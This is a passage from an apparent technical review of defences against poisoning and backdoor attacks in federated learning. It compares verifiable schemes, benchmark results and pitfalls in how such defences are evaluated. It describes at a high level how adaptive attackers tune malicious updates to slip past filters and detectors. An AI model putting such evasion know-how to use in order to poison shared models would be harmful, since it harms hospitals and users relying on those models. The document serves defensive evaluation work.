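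The 0.81 is more informative, because calling every client honest would score only 60% at that fraction. But it still means that about six of the 30 clients are misclassified. They could be half of the 12 attackers or a third of the 18 honest clients, and an evaluator would need the separate error rates to know which.

A perfect score under Mimic is also puzzling. An exact copy has the same similarity as the original, so a filter that rejects the copies also rejects the honest client they came from. Detection then can't exceed 29 out of 30, or 97%. Either the published score is rounded or the attackers copied something else, such as an update from an earlier round. Copying an honest client's current update would also require knowledge that the attackers don't have under the threat model.

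A defense can produce a good model without high detection accuracy. Under Min-Sum and Min-Max with 10% attackers, FLAegis has a detection accuracy of about 0.72 on FEMNIST, below the 0.90 it would get by labeling every client honest. It must have misjudged about eight clients, at least five of them honest. Yet its average accuracy degradation on FEMNIST is the lowest of all the methods, because its second layer makes up for many of these mistakes.

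### What it costs to prove the filter

The prototype runs in Python on a virtual machine with an Intel Core Ultra 7 165H processor and 32 GB of memory, and the benchmarks average 20 runs. The paper reports that the server can generate the proofs, and others can check them, "within minutes", and that the proofs take up hundreds of megabytes. The exact times appear only as plotted curves. The proofs for the similarities and the final average grow with d × N, while the proof for the threshold decisions depends mainly on N.

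The benchmark's four pairs of d and N were chosen to show this scaling and have no stated connection to the three trained networks. By a rough estimate from the layer sizes, the Synthetic network, with 16,389 parameters and 20 clients, fits within the precision limit of the prototype's settings. The FEMNIST network does not, because its convolutional layers alone have 33,328 parameters and the limit for 30 clients is about 24,700.

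If its convolutions use no padding or pooling, the FEMNIST network has about 192,000 parameters. Each client publishes one commitment per parameter, and each commitment takes 29 bytes on the prototype's elliptic curve. The commitments total 5.6 MB per client, about seven times the size of the plain update, and 167 MB per round for 30 clients, not counting proofs.

For larger systems, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* gives estimates instead of measurements. The estimates assume a rented server, a faster cryptographic library and a 256-bit curve. The last two columns cover an optional proof by each client that it scaled its update correctly.

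| Parameters | Clients | Server proves | Verifier checks | Each client proves its input | Verifier checks all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s | 16 s | 17 s |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 s | 86 s | 156 s | 168 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s | 16 s | 168 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 156 s | 1,682 s |

At least one of the proving times seems wrong. According to the published operation counts, proving should take nearly ten times as long with ten times as many parameters, but the estimated time rises only 1.4-fold with 100 clients and 5-fold with 1,000. The checking times grow about tenfold, as expected.

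Without the optional input proof, the scheme relies on the server to reject badly scaled updates, so a dishonest server working with a malicious client could let one through. An evaluator who wants to cover that case must add the last two columns. With a million parameters and 1,000 clients, checking then takes 42 minutes per round instead of 14, and 30 rounds take 21 hours. That may be acceptable for hospitals, since *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* describes extra hours of computation as tolerable for medical imaging.

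### PRoVeFL: stronger rules between two servers

*PRoVeFL* can use a rule that is both good and provable because it splits the work between two or more servers. The servers calculate on encrypted updates, decrypt only disguised intermediate results, and check each other. The disguise multiplies every value by the same secret number, which preserves their order, so the servers can sort values and compare distances without encryption. These operations are enough for Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, which weights clients by their similarity to an update that the server trains on a small trusted dataset. The scheme remains secure if at least one server is honest.

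*PRoVeFL* tests robustness by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10%, 20% and 40% malicious clients. The clients use either a backdoor attack or Trim, an untargeted attack designed against aggregation rules that discard extreme values. All three aggregation rules tested reach about 90% accuracy without attackers. *PRoVeFL* describes the drop in accuracy with 40% malicious clients as minimal, but shows the results under attack only in a plot.

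The close match between the encrypted and unencrypted runs is the most useful result, because it shows that encryption doesn't change what the combining rules do. The evidence on robustness is weaker. The main text reports accuracy under the backdoor attack but no attack success rate, and a successful backdoor barely changes accuracy. *PRoVeFL* also doesn't test Min-Max or Min-Sum. It mentions them only as combining rules that it can't support, although they are attacks.

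The network's description also needs checking, because *PRoVeFL* calls it ResNet-18 but gives it 273,000 parameters, the size of ResNet-20. Using ResNet-18, which has about 11 million, would hardly change accuracy but would multiply every overhead by 40.

The speed comparisons use a simple limit on the size of each entry rather than the rules in the robustness test, because the rival scheme ELSA doesn't support more complex defences. With 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, each server needs 3.5 seconds, against 31 seconds for ELSA and 458 seconds for Prio. The figures below show how much traffic the stronger rules add with 100,000 parameters and two servers.

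| Clients | Size limit | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 GB | 0.03 GB | 0.06 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 100 | 0.005 GB | 0.26 GB | 2.3 GB | 13 GB |
| 200 | 0.005 GB | 0.53 GB | 5.9 GB | 26 GB |

Krum compares all pairs of clients, so doubling the clients from 100 to 200 should roughly quadruple its traffic. In the table, traffic only doubles, which suggests that the last figure is too low.

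*PRoVeFL* states that the work needed for verification doesn't depend on the number of clients, but its own protocol contradicts this. For Krum, the checking server tests every parameter for every pair of clients. The nine-minute Krum check in the earlier million-parameter example therefore covers just one pair. Checking all 2,016 pairs among 64 clients would take almost 13 days.

The trimmed mean does better because *PRoVeFL* sorts with a comparison network, which avoids comparing every pair. For 64 clients, the network has 543 comparisons, which would take about seven and a half hours at 50 seconds each. FLTrust needs one check per client, or about 1.8 hours in total. Checking many equations together could reduce all these times, but the published protocol checks them one by one. Until someone measures the checks at realistic sizes, there is little reason to think that *PRoVeFL* verifies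 strong rules faster than the cosine filter.

### Ten hospitals and a blockchain

In *Blockchain-based Federated Learning with SMPC Model Verification Against Poisoning Attack*, Kalapaaking, Khalil and Yi (2023) test each client's model before combining it with the others. A cloud provider runs the encrypted model on trusted images and rejects it if it performs too badly. Blockchain nodes then combine the accepted models and keep the result only if most of the nodes get the same hash.

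In the simulation, ten hospitals trained ResNet-18 on two sets of small medical images, OCTMNIST (retinal scans in four classes) and TissueMNIST (kidney cells in eight). Each hospital received an equal share of the data. The attackers flipped labels.

| Malicious hospitals | Accuracy lost on OCTMNIST | Accuracy lost on TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 7 points | 9 points |
| 5 of 10 | 22 points | 26 points |

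Kalapaaking and colleagues also write that accuracy fell from 65% to as low as 30%. The 30% may come from the worst round rather than the end of training, but they don't explain the difference.

With the filter on, accuracy returned to normal even when half the hospitals were malicious. But the attack was easy to detect. The poisoned models scored only about 30%, while the average client on OCTMNIST reached around 50% without an attack, so many thresholds between the two would have worked. Attacks such as LIE or Min-Max would leave the attackers' models much closer to the honest ones. A backdoored model would probably also pass the filter, because the trusted images don't contain the trigger.

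Kalapaaking and colleagues define a successful attack as one that raises the error on the classes whose labels the attacker flips, but they report only overall accuracy. If an attack affects one of four equally common classes, and the model's accuracy on that class falls from 72% to 12%, overall accuracy falls by 15 points. Results for each class would show that the whole drop comes from patients with one disease.

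Encryption added about 200 seconds to the test of a model. Kalapaaking and colleagues consider this insignificant, but it would add about 14 hours in total if the provider had to test every hospital's model this way in each of the 25 rounds, one model at a time. The blockchain steps were much faster, and with 20 nodes, verifying the combined model took about 220 ms and recording it took 270 ms.

The check that takes those 220 ms is much narrower than the cosine filter's proof. The nodes confirm that they combined the accepted models in the same way, but nothing proves that the cloud provider tested the models honestly or applied the same threshold to everyone. A dishonest provider could reject an honest hospital's model, and the hospital would have no evidence to dispute it.

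## How the choice of test changes a robustness result

How well the trimmed mean appears to resist poisoning can depend heavily on the test dataset. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) attacked it with STATOPT while 20% of the clients were malicious. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST and by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. The rule, the attack and the attacker fraction were the same, so an evaluator who tested only on MNIST would have mistaken the ease of the dataset for robustness in the trimmed mean.

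### Six pitfalls in 50 papers

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and found six recurring weaknesses in the experiments.

| Pitfall | How common it is | How it distorts the result |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets that resist poisoning by themselves | About 30% use only MNIST | The defence gets credit for an easy task |
| Evenly mixed client data | About 50% | Honest updates lie close together, so attackers stand out |
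| Slow training methods | About 40% use FedSGD | Attackers get more rounds in which to do damage |
| Small settings only | Only 24% test large numbers of devices | Problems with scale stay out of sight |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | The defence never meets an attacker that tries to evade it |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% measure individual clients | Losses for some clients or classes disappear in the average |

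In FedSGD, each client computes one gradient per round, while in FedAvg each client trains for one or more passes over its data. Training with FedSGD takes many more rounds, which exaggerates the damage from an attack and makes a new defence look more useful than it would in a system that trains quickly.

### Three defences tested again

Khan and colleagues also retested two more elaborate defences. FLDetector expels clients whose updates stray from predictions based on their earlier updates. FedRecover repairs a model after an attack. It uses stored updates to estimate the honest clients' new ones, so those clients don't have to repeat all their training.

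FedRecover did well on MNIST, a simple dataset, where it raised accuracy from 80% after the attack to 91%, one point below the original model. It ended 11 points below the original model on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR-10. FLDetector caught every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without expelling an honest client, but it missed every attacker on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates on FEMNIST already differ widely because people's handwriting differs, so a malicious update doesn't stand out.

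The method of simulating uneven data can also change a robustness result. One common method sorts clients into groups whose members hold nearly identical mixtures of classes. Another uses the Dirichlet distribution, which varies both the classes and the amount of data from client to client. At the most uneven settings on Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean reached 84% accuracy with the first method and 86% with the second when nobody attacked. Under the STATOPT attack, accuracy fell by nine points to 75% with the first method and by 27 points to 59% with the second. Dyn-Opt, a stronger attack that adjusts to the data in every round, lowered accuracy on the Dirichlet split to 51%.

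FedRecover's original evaluation used FedSGD on MNIST for 2,000 rounds, and the attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds with FedAvg, and the same attack lowered accuracy only to 96%, so FedRecover had little accuracy to recover.

FedRecover's advantage over retraining from scratch is doubtful. In one comparison, FedRecover asked the clients for real updates in 20% of the rounds and reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining with only the honest clients for the same 40 rounds reached about 80%. FedRecover also had to store about 200 GB of old updates in one MNIST experiment. Evaluators should therefore compare a recovery method with retraining that requires the same amount of work from clients, as well as with the poisoned model.

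Khan and colleagues showed how overall accuracy can mislead by removing 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class except one. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% on the balanced dataset. But the common class scored 64.3% and the mean of the ten per-class accuracies was only 27%, so the other nine classes must have averaged about 23%, compared with about 45% in the balanced test. If the common class were healthy patients, the model with the higher overall accuracy would miss more disease.

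### Rankings that depend on training and data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with even and uneven data splits and two training methods, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The training methods were FedSGD and FedOpt. In FedOpt, clients train for several passes, and at the settings they chose it works like equally weighted FedAvg.

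The table shows accuracy on MNIST, averaged over eight attacks designed to lower it. DnC discards updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most. SignGuard compares updates by how many of their entries are positive or negative. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, assuming that attackers act alike.

| Combining rule | FedSGD, even data | FedSGD, uneven data | FedOpt, even data | FedOpt, uneven data |
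|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 75.1% | 56.5% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 72.0% | 45.8% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 85.9% | 59.7% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 90.8% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 97.6% | 74.5% |
| SignGuard | 72.2% | 54.7% | 95.5% | 74.2% |
| FoolsGold | 85.1% | 81.1% | 73.4% | 41.5% |

With uneven data, FoolsGold ranks second among the defences under FedSGD and second to last under FedOpt. SignGuard barely beats plain averaging under FedSGD with even data, yet it is one of the best rules under FedOpt. Krum does worse than plain averaging in all four settings. Only FLTrust stays near the top throughout, but many systems can't supply the trusted dataset it needs.

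The difference between the training methods may have other causes, because the FedSGD runs had 50 clients, the FedOpt runs had 20, and the attacker fractions also differed. The comparison between even and uneven data under the same training method is more reliable. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues averaged the results over both datasets and training methods, every defence did worse on uneven data.

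Uneven data also changes which attacks are the most dangerous. Under FedSGD on MNIST with even data, Min-Max was one of the mildest attacks and left the average defence at 87.2% accuracy. With uneven data, it cut accuracy to 27.6%, and only Min-Sum did more damage. Testing Min-Max only on even data would therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a consortium of hospitals with different patients.

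The benchmark results seem to conflict with Khan and colleagues' description of random noise and reversed updates as naive attacks. On CIFAR-10, random noise did the most damage of the eight attacks, lowering average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%. The subtler LIE lowered it only to 70.1%, because its strength setting did not suit the dataset. Part of the gap arises because the averages include defences with little protection against crude outliers. A good test therefore needs both naive and subtle attacks, with the subtle ones tuned to each dataset.

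A defence's rank also depends on the attacker's goal. When attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 68.8% with the median and 60.2% with Krum. For targeted attacks, most of them backdoors, the attack success rate was 9.0% with Krum and 54.5% with the median. The rate with plain averaging was 57.9%, so the median gave almost no protection against targeted attacks.

### Attackers that real systems may never meet

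By contrast, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that poisoning research gives attackers powers they would rarely have in practice.

Some simulations give attackers fixed participation, which lets a set number of them into every round. Large systems instead choose clients at random. In Chen and colleagues' example, the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, and an attacker must control 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four picked. The exact number is 69, because the server cannot pick the same client twice, but the argument holds. An attacker with ten clients would get four or more picked in fewer than 1% of rounds.

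Their second example understates the risk from an attacker who controls several clients. They calculate that an attack over five consecutive rounds has a one in 100,000 chance, but that is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. If the attacker controls ten clients, at least one of them takes part in about 67% of rounds, and the chance that at least one takes part in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13%.

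Many attacks require control of 20% to 50% of the clients, but Chen and colleagues consider 1% to 10% realistic because breaking into devices costs money. Some attacks also require the attacker to see the honest clients' updates. The attacker then has to wait for the slowest honest client and may miss the deadline for submitting its own update.

Simulations with identical clients also remove obstacles that attacks would face on real devices. Those devices differ in speed, connection and data, so some train less than others and some fail to upload anything. Chen and colleagues built these differences into their test system. They found that several backdoor attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets under idealised conditions, but that results under practical conditions depended heavily on the attack and the dataset. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one attack stayed effective while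 three others succeeded far less often. Several attacks still worked well on images and text, so backdoors remain a threat.

Chen and colleagues also average the attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds and report how much it varies. If the rate alternates between 90% and 10% during those rounds, the final round alone could give either number. The average is 50%, and the standard deviation of 40 points shows how unstable the attack is. On Purchase100, another tabular dataset, one attack reached a high success rate only at a setting where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would probably notice.

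Their comparison changes participation, data and devices together, so it can't show how much each one matters. The published results cover only backdoors, and the simulation has 100 clients, far fewer than a phone keyboard app would have.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Tests with weak attacks or easy datasets overstate how well a defence works, while tests that assume unrealistic attackers overstate the danger of poisoning. Both errors can occur in the same paper, and they may not cancel out.

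The two criticisms conflict in Khan and colleagues' own retests. Their default attacker controls 20% of the clients and sees every honest update, a kind of attacker that Chen and colleagues consider impractical. The trimmed mean's heavy losses on CIFAR-10 therefore show what a very strong attacker could do, and a typical one may do much less damage. Such a test is still useful, because a defence that survives it should also survive weaker attackers.

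The studies also seem to disagree about uneven data. Khan and colleagues and Zhang, Liu and colleagues find that it makes attacks more harmful, while Chen and colleagues list it among the conditions that weaken them. The difference probably comes from the defences. Chen and colleagues test plain FedAvg, which does not filter out suspicious updates. A robust rule has to tell malicious updates from unusual honest ones, which is harder when the honest ones vary more. Chen and colleagues' data is also only mildly uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, compared with 0.5 in the benchmark and as low as 0.1 in Khan and colleagues' tests. Lower values mean more uneven data.

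### Attacker fractions for hospitals and phones

A test that models a few hospitals needs high attacker fractions. In a group of five, one compromised hospital is 20% of the clients and two are 40%, so an attacker fraction of 1% to 10% would mean no attackers. Fixed participation is also realistic here, because small groups of organisations usually all take part in every round. The evaluator can test every whole number of attackers from one to just under half the group.

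The fraction of attackers strongly affects the results. In a separate test on MNIST, Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised it from 10% to 48%. Average accuracy fell by about 35% for Krum and about 20% for the backdoor defence FLAME, but only about 1% for FLTrust and DnC. Hospitals that tested with only 10% attackers would have little reason to prefer DnC to Krum.

The same percentages are much less plausible in a system with millions of phones. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from about 300,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds. An attacker would need about 60,000 devices to control 20% of that system. The table shows what smaller shares would mean in the same system.

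| Attacker fraction | Devices under the attacker's control | Average number of attackers per round | Rounds with at least one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1% | 3,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 2% | 6,000 | 1 | 64% |
| 5% | 15,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 20% | 60,000 | 10 | nearly 100% |

STATOPT did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious and the server used plain averaging, which has no defence. Khan and colleagues describe the model as unaffected below 5% in one passage and below 2% in another. They also report that a 2022 study by Shejwalkar and others found some damage on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase even when only 0.01% of clients were malicious. The safe fraction depends on the task, so the Stack Overflow result shouldn't serve as a general limit.

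The Stack Overflow test also covers only an attack on overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that a backdoor needs as many devices. The cost argument applies to breaking into real phones, but an attacker who can register fake ones might cheaply control a higher fraction of clients. For an app with verified devices, a sensible main test is to let the attacker control 1% of clients or less. If enrolment is open, the evaluator should add stress tests at 5% and 20%. In both cases, the simulation should choose clients at random.

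Scale can also make a defence unusable. The Stack Overflow run had about 300,000 users but only 75,000 participation slots, so at least three quarters of the users never took part. FLDetector and FedRecover rely on each client's past updates, so Khan and colleagues conclude that neither is compatible with such a system.

### Attackers who know the rule

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses its updates to get past it. Designers should expect such attackers in verifiable systems, because verifiers must know which rule the server claims to have applied to check a proof. Standard attacks such as LIE or Min-Max are hard to detect, but they are not tailored to each new filter.

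Khan and colleagues designed an attack specifically for FLDetector and ran it in 32 settings, combining four datasets, two training methods and four attacker fractions. Some attackers escaped detection in 30 of the settings. Every attacker escaped in all eight FEMNIST settings, but FLDetector had failed on FEMNIST before the attackers adapted. Every attacker also escaped in 12 of the other 24 settings. On MNIST with FedSGD, FLDetector also expelled 39% to 48% of the honest clients.

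A detector's mistakes carry over into any later step that relies on it. When FedRecover was given a client list that missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly removed 30% of the honest clients, it recovered to 67% accuracy instead of 82%.

When clients must prove that their updates are within a length limit, as in ACORN, the limit restricts even an attacker who knows it exactly. If all clients have equal weight and a fraction f of them are malicious, the attackers can contribute at most f × B to the average, where B is the limit. With a limit of 5, that is 1 when 20% of the clients are malicious and 0.005 when 0.1% are. The limit therefore works best in large systems with few attackers, although small contributions in the same direction can add up over many rounds.

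The benchmark provides some evidence of how much such a limit helps, because it tested norm clipping, which shortens updates that exceed a limit instead of rejecting them.

| Average result | Plain average | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | 62.4% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy under untargeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 65.4% |
| Success rate of targeted attacks, MNIST | 76.7% | 75.6% |
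| Success rate of targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | 57.9% | 54.5% |

Clipping recovered eight to 15 points of accuracy but hardly affected the targeted attacks, because a backdoor doesn't need a large update. Chen and colleagues argue that a careful attacker would avoid enlarging its updates, since that damages ordinary accuracy and attracts attention. Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept the attacks close to their original settings, so these figures don't show what an attacker could do with updates tuned to the size limit. Requiring proof that updates are within the limit makes it harder to evade, but an update within the limit has the same effect with or without the proof.

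*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* relies on hiding rejection decisions to deny adaptive attackers feedback, but the reported attacks don't test whether this works. Although the scheme treats the threshold as public, an attacker still can't see how similar its update is to the total, because that depends on the honest clients' updates. Hiding the decisions gives no protection if the attacker works with the server.

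An evaluator could measure the benefit of hiding the decisions by running the same adaptive attack with them hidden and with them revealed, then comparing the damage. For the proofs themselves, the closest published example is OPFL's test, in which the attackers knew all the limits and still failed when the committee checked every step.

### The checklist applied to two verifiable schemes

The table applies the six pitfalls to the two schemes that combine proofs with robust rules.

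| Pitfall | *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* | *PRoVeFL* |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | Mostly avoided: images, tables and text | Partly avoided: harder than MNIST, but only CIFAR-10 |
| Even data | FEMNIST is uneven by nature if each client keeps its own writers | CIFAR-10 has equal classes, so any unevenness has to come from the split |
| Slow training | Avoided: one full pass per round | Possible: the protocol has clients send gradients, as in FedSGD |
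| Small settings | 20 or 30 clients, which suits organisations but not phones | Up to 200 clients in the cost tests, with 10% to 40% attackers in the robustness test |
| Simple attacks | Mostly avoided: five attacks besides label flipping, but none made for its filter | Partly avoided: one attack made for trimming rules and one backdoor |
| Overall accuracy only | Averages over honest clients, plus detection accuracy | Overall accuracy, even for the backdoor |

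Both schemes were tested with attacker fractions that suit a small group of hospitals, so neither result is good evidence that the scheme would resist attacks in a phone app. For the hospitals, the most useful extra test would be an attack designed for each scheme's own rule, with the attack success rate and the accuracy at every hospital reported alongside the overall accuracy.
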